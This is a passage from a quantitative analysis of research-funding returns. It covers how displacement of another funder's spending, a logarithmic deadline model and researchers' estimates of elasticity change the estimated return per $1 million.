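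Displacement matters less in the table because the other funder spends its savings on something useful. If it wasted them, raising the share covered from zero to 80% would cut the return from 0.060 to 0.012. If its next-best project returned 0.1 units per $1 million, displacement would raise the return, from 0.060 with no displacement to 0.076 at 40%.

If the results matter only at a deadline, and total spending on the agenda will triple by then, the logarithmic model reduces the 0.06 to 0.02, before accounting for displacement.

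To check the elasticity, a funder can adapt Taylor's method and ask researchers what share of the benefit they would have achieved with half the money. If the elasticity is constant, an answer of 62% implies an elasticity of 0.7, 81% implies 0.3, and 93% implies 0.1. If researchers can't choose between 62% and 93%, the funder can't narrow the fourfold range in the table.
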